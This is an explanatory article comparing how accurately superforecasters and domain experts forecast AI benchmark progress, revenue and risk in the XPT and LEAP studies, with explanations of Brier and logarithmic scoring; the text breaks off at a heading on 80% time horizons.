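# Superforecasters and AI practitioners on near-term AI progress: their accuracy, their reasoning and their disagreements

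## Who are superforecasters, and how are their forecasts scored?

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusual accuracy in estimating the probability of future events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock coined the word for the best performers in a series of forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015. They earned their record mostly on geopolitical questions, such as those about elections, wars, treaties and whether leaders would lose power. Researchers have since also asked them about AI, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and, from 2025, in a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is Tetlock, runs both projects. Superforecasters' accuracy on geopolitics may not carry over to AI.

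### The tournament and the top 2%

Tetlock began studying forecasting in the 1980s, when he started collecting checkable predictions from political and economic specialists and waiting to see which came true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock's 2005 book on the results found the specialists barely more accurate than random guessing.

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, opened the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme to find better ways of getting forecasts from people and combining them. Five university teams competed. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues,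 2019) reports over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project selected superforecasters. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, who took about two hours of psychological and political tests. The researchers randomly assigned them to twelve conditions. Some volunteers took a 45-minute training module, and some worked alone while others worked in teams of up to 25. At the end of the year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each condition and put these 60 people in five teams of 12. They were the first superforecasters, and the project repeated the selection each year, taking roughly the top 2%.

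The 60 superforecasters did not slide back towards the average in their second year, as they should have if luck had produced the ranking. Their forecasts in the first week of a question averaged 0.25 on the tournament's error scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, compared with 0.46 for untrained people working alone and 0.40 for trained people in ordinary teams. In a question's last week, the figures were 0.07, 0.26 and 0.16 respectively. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports the same persistence two years running. AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed the evidence, reports some slippage, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next.

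Those second-year scores reflect circumstances as well as talent, because by then the 60 were working together and sharing news and arguments. Mellers and colleagues therefore conclude in the 2015 paper that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The better forecasters in the project knew more about politics and scored higher on intelligence tests than the rest. The strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often a person updated a forecast.

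A second route to becoming a superforecaster opened after the tournaments. Good Judgment Inc, a company that Tetlock cofounded, hosts open forecasting contests and certifies a small number of entrants. Some of the 60 superforecasters in LEAP qualified by each route, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* puts the company's own network at nearly 200 people.

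### What the record covers

A typical ACE question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%, and they wrote the resolution criteria (the rules for deciding the outcome) to leave little room for dispute.

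In the best-known result, reported by the Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. AI Impacts quotes a version with a smaller gap, in which superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than regular forecasters at 100. The two need not conflict, since telling events apart is only one component of accuracy. Both show a large advantage, but they cover forecasts only up to about a year ahead.

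The evidence does not support the claim in Good Judgment's *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts, who had classified information, by over 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (two forum contributors and a research consultancy), explains that the figure comes from comparing a prediction market, where analysts traded on outcomes, with a weighted statistical blend of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. A Good Judgment representative later confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. When the volunteers traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts, so part of the 30% came from the method of combining forecasts.

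Superforecasters' track record covers time spans similar to those of questions about AI over the next year, but different subjects. For example, one version of their training module warned against overpredicting change, which is sensible advice when most governments survive most years. Another told forecasters to extrapolate when a quantity moves continuously, as many measures of AI do. A forecaster could reach quite different numbers on the same AI question depending on which lesson they applied.

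### Four groups that debates run together

Arguments about AI forecasts often set "forecasters" against "experts". At least four kinds of people hide behind those two words.

Most superforecasters are generalists. They earned the title by one of the two routes above, neither of which requires them to have trained a model or used a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision).

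Skilled forecasters who work on AI have a strong public record on forecasting platforms or in tournaments, and follow AI closely as part of their job. Many hold no certificate, but this is weak evidence about their skill. According to Yagudin's own colleagues, a team that included Yagudin finished the CSET Foretell tournament with a relative score four times better than that of the "top forecaster" team, helped by technicalities.

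Domain experts are people a study recruits for their knowledge of a subject. LEAP's panel of more than 330 experts includes computer scientists and people from the AI industry, but also economists and policy specialists. The "expert median" from such a panel is therefore not the median view of people who build AI.

AI practitioners build AI systems or do technical work with them every day. Some sit on expert panels. Most have never had a forecast scored, and those who post predictions online usually don't specify how to tell whether the predictions came true.

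There is less evidence comparing generalists with experts than the reputation of superforecasting suggests. Technicalities and colleagues found surprisingly few studies, and in the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. They also thought, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might help more in machine learning than elsewhere, because forecasting new capabilities requires understanding them. They suggested recruiting competent practitioners who like forecasting.

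### Brier and logarithmic scores

One event can't show whether a 70% forecast was right or wrong, so tournaments score the stated probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both, though some platforms flip the sign of the logarithmic score, so higher is better.

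Suppose the question is whether an AI system will pass a certain exam by December. Ana says 70% and Ben says 95%.

| | Ana (70%) | Ben (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the system passes | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.49 | 0.9025 |
| Logarithmic score if it passes | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Logarithmic score if it does not | 1.20 | 3.00 |

Ben's Brier score is about 0.09 better than Ana's if the system passes and about 0.41 worse if it does not. His forecast therefore scores better on average only if the true chance of a pass is above 82.5%. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes even more heavily. If Ben had said 100% and been wrong, his Brier score would have been 1, the worst possible, and his logarithmic score would have been infinite.

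Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, only when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call such rules proper. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that their main results held whichever proper rule they used.

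Published Brier scores are hard to compare for two reasons. First, the formula varies. ACE used an older form that adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so on a yes/no question it gives double the figures in the table and runs from 0 to 2. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on the simple scale and 0.5 on the ACE scale. (AI Impacts gives 0.53 as the score for guessing in the tournament's second year, presumably because some questions had more than two answers. The best superforecaster that year scored 0.14.) Second, it is easier to score well on easy questions, so comparing scores from different tournaments is not very informative. Mellers and colleagues dealt with this by standardising scores within each question.

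ForecastBench, an FRI project, rates forecasters on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. Harford gives 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 62.8 for an ordinary human forecaster. By his explanation of the index, those figures correspond to simple Brier scores of about 0.10 and 0.14. Both index scores are closer to 50 than to 100, so even good scores leave a lot of uncertainty.

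### Medians and pooling

Most published forecasts of AI are medians, a term used in two ways. A group's median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. If five people say 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 95%, the median is 30%, while the one high answer raises the mean to 39%. When a question asks for a quantity, such as next year's best score on a test, each person also gives a median, which is the value they think the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. The panel's headline figure is then usually the median of these personal medians, and it doesn't show how wide a range each person thought possible.

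Pooling forecasts helps because part of each person's error is random. One forecaster has read a misleading article, another has misjudged a date, and across a group these errors tend to cancel. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, report that averaged forecasts beat a typical individual's almost entirely because averaging reduced this random error, or noise. To the researchers' surprise, noise reduction also accounted for more than half of the accuracy the project gained from training, teamwork and elite teams.

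Taking the median does not remove an error that all the forecasters share. If every member of a panel expects AI progress to slow down and it does not, the median will be too low, however large the panel is.

Averaging forecasts can also leave the result too close to 50%. If several people each arrive at 70% from different, reliable pieces of evidence, the combined evidence supports a higher probability. The Good Judgment Project therefore pushed its averages away from 50%, for instance from 70% to 90%, a technique called extremizing. Averages from teams of superforecasters did not need this adjustment, because the team members had already shared what they knew. Accuracy also depends on who is in the crowd. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that the advantage of elite crowds over less elite ones was substantially larger than the difference between using a prediction market and using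 a poll.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

Many forecasting questions about near-term AI progress concern benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions or faults to repair in real software, and researchers report the share that an AI system solves. Forecasters are usually asked to predict the best score that any system will reach by a given date, so a single strong release can settle the question. Once the leading systems solve nearly every task, the benchmark can no longer measure improvement, and researchers call it saturated. A high score also doesn't show how much useful work companies get out of a system, which is the subject of separate forecasts.

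METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon, which has no fixed ceiling. Its researchers estimate how long a skilled human takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run an AI system on the tasks and record which ones it completes. Systems generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fit a falling curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate. It is measured in human working time, and the AI system may take far less.

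The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. It is shorter than the 50% horizon because systems are more reliable on shorter, easier tasks. In a simple version of the curve, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. With *b* = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of *h*, so a system with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of thirty minutes. The gap is wider if the curve is flatter. A horizon forecast that doesn't state the success rate is therefore very ambiguous.

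Forecasters often express growth in time horizons as a doubling time. A two-hour horizon that doubles every six months reaches eight hours after a year, and one that doubles every four months reaches sixteen. Two people who disagree by those two months will therefore differ by a factor of two on next year's horizon.

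## How accurate were the forecasts of AI made in 2021 and 2022?

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The evidence comes mainly from a contest commissioned in 2021 by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, and from the XPT, which FRI ran a year later. The XPT included certified superforecasters. Steinhardt's contest used professional forecasters from the platform Hypermind, whom some later accounts call superforecasters.

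### The Hypermind forecasts

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters to predict the best score that any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. MATH, which the group had built, consists of problems from mathematics competitions. The others were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level; Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise actions in videos; and adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether it still recognises pictures that someone has altered to mislead it.

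*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the Hypermind forecasters as professionals who earn money by giving accurate probabilities. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years. The forecasters' first-year forecasts turned out as follows.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
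| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 percentage points, and it rose by 43. They had also given probability distributions, which show how likely they thought each result was. The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the crowd's credible intervals (the ranges that forecasters thought very likely to contain the answer) and far into the upper tail. The results on video and altered pictures were less likely than average under the forecasts, but not shocking.

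Unlucky timing made the forecasters' error on MATH look worse. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google published it on the day the question resolved. A day earlier the best score was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters had not expected the score to pass 50% until 2025, so their forecast for the following year would still have been badly wrong.

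The forecasts may also have suffered because Hypermind's contest software limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions, commented under Steinhardt's post that without the limit there was a 40% chance the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval. But he thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

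Steinhardt could also check this against a separate forecast, for which he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI. They forecast the best MATH score in 2026, using a tool with no limit on the distribution. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given only about a 25% chance that AI systems would beat it by 2026.

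None of this is direct evidence about superforecasters. Steinhardt called Lifland a superforecaster, but Lifland replied that he did not hold the title, though some people now use the word for anyone with a good general record. Steinhardt later called the whole Hypermind group superforecasters, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the label. But the contest recruited through Hypermind, not from the ACE top 2% or Good Judgment's certified network.

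### The second year

Forecasters made a second round of predictions in the summer of 2022, when they could see how wrong the first round had been. This time Steinhardt also registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with those from Hypermind and from Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, which researchers obtained by training GPT-4 further on solutions written out step by step. Hypermind forecast this well, since its distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's or Metaculus's and still included the result. On MMLU, however, GPT-4's score was again far outside Hypermind's distribution. Steinhardt had expected Hypermind's MMLU forecast to be too low. In July 2022 its median for the following June was 72.5%, and he pointed out that combining two existing systems should already give 74.2%.

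Steinhardt's own forecasts were good on both benchmarks. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged the Metaculus crowd's forecasts slightly better than his own. He notes that two questions are very few to judge by.

A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT commented that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Some of the apparent uncertainty about future research was therefore uncertainty about what an AI company had already done.

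### How the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change. The participants were probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One published summary has these two numbers reversed, but 88 superforecasters reportedly answered the question on an AI catastrophe by 2100.

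Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate groups. After these groups discussed the questions, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate. Participants could revise their forecasts until the end of October.

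The tournament needed two kinds of incentive because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to reward forecasters in 2022. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, the plan for tournaments of this kind, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed keeping strict accountability for short-term accuracy while trying new methods on long-run questions. For the long-run questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. It also gave bonuses to participants who did this well and wrote persuasive explanations.

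There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to forecast under reciprocal scoring or an ordinary proper scoring rule, on questions whose answers would become known. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group with neither incentive. However, reciprocal scoring would reward conformity if all the forecasters shared a mistake, and the study provides little evidence about forecasts for the end of the century, which no one can check yet.

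The experts who finished the tournament were an unusual sample. Readers discussing FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) noted from the full report that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Several participants in the tournament wrote in the same discussion that the work was slow and tiring. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast, and recalled that teammates often took more than a week to give feedback.

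There were also few AI specialists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists answers from only nine domain experts and 32 to 34 superforecasters to one question about when advanced AI would exist. A couple of unusually well-informed people could have moved the experts' median on a question like this.

### What the XPT participants expected from AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including those about the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. Participants had also forecast when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

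| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes were unlikely. The domain experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

Many superforecasters began the tournament with outdated information. Steinhardt reports that in the first stage, around the time Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%. The AI experts' forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because the experts had already heard about Minerva. Superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and at least one participant cited the first Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

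The revised forecasts still looked low a year later. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. All four figures would have been about 5% if Metaculus had agreed with the XPT participants about the upper tail. Steinhardt therefore ranked the XPT's AI experts above its superforecasters and both above Hypermind, and the probabilities in the table support his ordering of the two XPT groups.

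Participants also seem to have underestimated spending. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, a post written with FRI, Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while the median expert expected $60 million. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated the figure for 2023 at $60 million, already well above the superforecasters' median for 2024.

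### The Olympiad forecast under two scoring rules

The forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% can be treated as answers to a yes/no question about whether AI would reach gold by July 2025. How much worse the 2.3% forecast was depends a lot on the scoring rule.

| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Domain experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, given that AI reached gold | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Logarithmic score, given that AI reached gold | 3.77 | 2.45 |
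| Brier score if it had not | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Logarithmic score if it had not | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Both forecasts had very poor Brier scores, and the experts' was only slightly better. For an event that happened, the score depends on how far the forecast was from 100%, and 2.3% and 8.6% were both far from it.

The logarithmic score depends instead on the ratio between probabilities. The two groups' scores differ by 3.77 − 2.45 = 1.32, the natural logarithm of 3.7, because the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The superforecasters treated gold by 2025 as roughly a 1-in-43 event, and the experts treated it as a 1-in-12 event. This difference would matter to someone deciding whether to prepare for the possibility, but it is mostly obscured in the Brier score.

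A single outcome doesn't prove that 8.6% was the better forecast given what people knew in 2022. Under the Brier rule, the experts' forecast scores better on average if the true chance was above about 5.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. Under the logarithmic rule, the threshold is about 4.8%. I.M.O. gold may have been an unlikely event that happened anyway, though it was only one of several surprises.

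### Do four AI questions count as four?

A defender of the superforecasters could object that these four surprises had a single cause. Language models got much better at almost everything between 2022 and 2025, and all four questions measured things that a better language model does better. Anyone who failed to foresee that advance would have been wrong on all four.

The Hypermind results give this objection some support. Forecasts were far too low on the two language-model benchmarks but only somewhat too low on video, and they were too optimistic on altered pictures. So the forecasters don't seem to have underestimated AI research in general.

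The objection makes a large difference to the arithmetic. If the four outcomes were independent, the probability of all four would be the product of the figures in the table, which is about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the domain experts. The results would then favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the probability of all four would equal that of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. The results would then favour the experts by only 3.7 to 1.

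The truth is between these two figures. The gains did not all have the same cause. In an analysis of the year to June 2023, Steinhardt attributes the improvement on MMLU mainly to scaling up the models, while the improvement on MATH also seems to have come from training a model to write out its solutions in steps. The forecasts of training costs are partly separate evidence because they concern how much companies would spend, but companies spent more partly because language models were improving.

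Even if the four questions amount to one, the superforecasters gave that one event a very low probability. A forecaster who realises that a single advance could settle several questions at once should be less confident that all her forecasts will be right. The results are good evidence that both groups expected too little from language models and that superforecasters expected less than the experts did. But the possible overlap between the questions makes the results weak evidence of how large the experts' advantage would be on new AI questions, especially with so few AI experts in the sample.

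### Accuracy across all 38 questions

Experts had an advantage on the AI questions, but across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between ranking 50th and 43rd out of 100 people, and was not statistically significant.

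Both groups were wrong about climate technology in the opposite direction. They expected too much progress, and the domain experts were further off.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

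Domain experts therefore forecast faster progress than superforecasters did on AI benchmarks and on both of these climate technologies. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI but less accurate in climate. The AI experts may have done better because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and not because they understood language models well. The XPT can't settle this, because the AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people and the comparison rests on only a handful of questions in each field.

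Participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below those of the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Yet individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. FRI explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

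This mix of questions also helps to explain how superforecasters could do badly on AI and still match the experts overall. A low probability will nearly always score well on a question such as whether a country will use a nuclear weapon by 2024, but assuming little change led to poor scores on the AI benchmarks.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which would place it around the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

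### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

FRI had hoped to use accuracy on the short-run questions to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. Those forecasts differed widely, with the median expert in the XPT giving a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, and the median superforecaster giving 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Domain experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

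*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much in four months of argument, despite payments for persuasive arguments. It also reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

So far the outcomes have not favoured either side. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The AI benchmark results do not refute superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, nor does their good overall record confirm those estimates.

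This test was never likely to be decisive, for two reasons. People who were very worried about AI and people who were not made similar forecasts on most of the shorter-run questions, and a question on which both groups agree can't show which is right. The accuracy scores also covered every topic in the tournament, so we can't tell from them whether the people who did best on the AI questions had different views about AI risk.

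The earlier results had seemed to favour the less worried participants. Those who best predicted other people's forecasts, the skill that reciprocal scoring rewards, gave lower estimates of every long-run risk. Accuracy about real events has not shown the same pattern, so skill at predicting other forecasters may not be a sign of being right about the long run.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. A no would be only very weak evidence for the superforecasters' forecast, because the two groups gave it similar chances, 99% and 91%.

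## How accurate have their forecasts been since 2025?

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since 2025. Experts expected far too little progress on difficult mathematics and programming, and superforecasters seem to have done no better. AI companies have also already earned more than superforecasters expected. Both groups have so far been right that AI would not quickly cause large job losses. Most of the evidence comes from LEAP, and some of it is provisional because many of the questions are about the end of 2026 or later.

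### How LEAP works

FRI launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the panel and its first three surveys. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one survey, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 were policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers FRI weights to match the US population.

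About once a month, FRI sends out a survey with five or six questions. When a question asks for a quantity, panelists usually give, along with their median, a low value that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below and a high value that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. If a forecaster judges her own uncertainty well, about half of the outcomes should fall between her low and high values.

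Superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for members of the public. They also wrote longer explanations, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain any mistakes they made. FRI pays experts $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000 for completing every survey, plus prizes for accuracy, which it measures with proper scoring rules.

FRI resolves some questions with outside data, such as a published benchmark score, and others by asking the panel again later. For example, it asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. FRI first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but changed the wording after readers pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability, since a panelist could answer 23% while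 being certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid".

The experts who took part differed from those FRI invited. Of the participants, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this and found that their main results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct the results if the lab employees who took part have different views from those who declined.

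### Forecasts and outcomes

Outcomes can already test, at least partly, the forecasts in this table.

| Question | Median forecast | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% (summer 2025) | 94% (September 2026) |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Experts 14% (November–December 2025) | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4, public 3 (April–May 2026) | 3 hours 6 minutes (May 2026) |
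| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion (July 2026) |
| Share of US work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | About 4% in most forecasts | 5.7% |

A good forecaster should expect outcomes to land above the median about half the time, so a single one is not a failure. The table is evidence of a shared error because nearly all the outcomes are on the same side of the forecasts and two are very far from them. However, the outcomes are not fully independent, because the questions overlap, as the XPT questions did, and better language models also help AI companies sell more.

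### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The best score was 19% when LEAP surveyed experts about it in the summer of 2025. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a best score of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. So AI systems took little more than a year to pass the level that the median expert had expected them to reach after more than five years.

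Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. He says his forecasts were higher than most, at 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Murphy and colleagues give the question's dates as 2025, 2027 and 2030, so he may have attached the 32% to the wrong year. That forecast was too low either way, but the error would be much smaller if it was for 2025.

Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters mostly agreed with experts across the first three surveys and expected slightly less progress overall. The typical superforecaster therefore probably did not come close to predicting 94% in 2026.

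Some forecasters did well on the same benchmark over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a different set of forecasts, for the end of 2025. The median forecast was about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. It was fairly close on OSWorld, which tests whether a system can operate a computer, and on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of faults in real software. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. (Epoch AI later revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so that forecast may not have been as close as it first seemed.)

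Forecasters did not underestimate progress on every benchmark in 2025. The larger surprise on FrontierMath came in 2026, when the best score rose by 54 points in about nine months.

### An unsolved mathematics problem

LEAP also asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians have solved only one of them. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), FRI surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

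In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the problems, the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd thinks the solution is probably real, but notes that no one has formally validated it and that validation could take several years. He had forecast a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

If the question resolves as yes, a 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of 2.30, both very poor. But even a correct proof might not resolve it by 2027, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Many of the less optimistic forecasters gave this as their reason for considering an early resolution almost impossible, however good AI became at mathematics. Their low forecasts are therefore weak evidence of what they thought AI could do.

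Other forecasters doubted the technology itself. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current systems could apply known techniques but did not seem able to do creative work at this level. If the proof is correct, it will be strong evidence against that argument, even if the prize committee does not accept the proof until 2029.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a LEAP survey conducted from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

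Soon after the survey, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the benchmark's problems from the third quarter of 2025. FRI reported the score and said that the 2026 question would resolve at 33% or higher. The median expert had expected it to take five years to reach that level, and FRI concluded that this expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. His figure probably comes from a newer set of problems or from a later test of a system released in 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, and according to a comment under FRI's post, the hard set at the time had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 53% on that many problems would mean solving eight. FRI gave the 33% figure after the survey closed on 20 December, so a rise to 53% on the same problems would have had to happen within days. The 33% figure is safer to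 use because FRI names both the system and the problems, but it is only a minimum for the final result.

Either score is more than double the experts' median. But there are only 15 problems, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points, and the forecast of 14% amounts to about two correct answers, three fewer than GPT-5.2 got. The commenter also pointed out that four earlier systems had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one AI system by only two. The score therefore exaggerates how suddenly AI improved, but the forecast was about the score, so it was still too low.

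There is less information about superforecasters on this question. Todd says that his own forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was well above average among superforecasters, experts and the public, so most superforecasters' forecasts were probably also too low. They also disagreed a lot with each other, and a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030.

### The 80% time horizon

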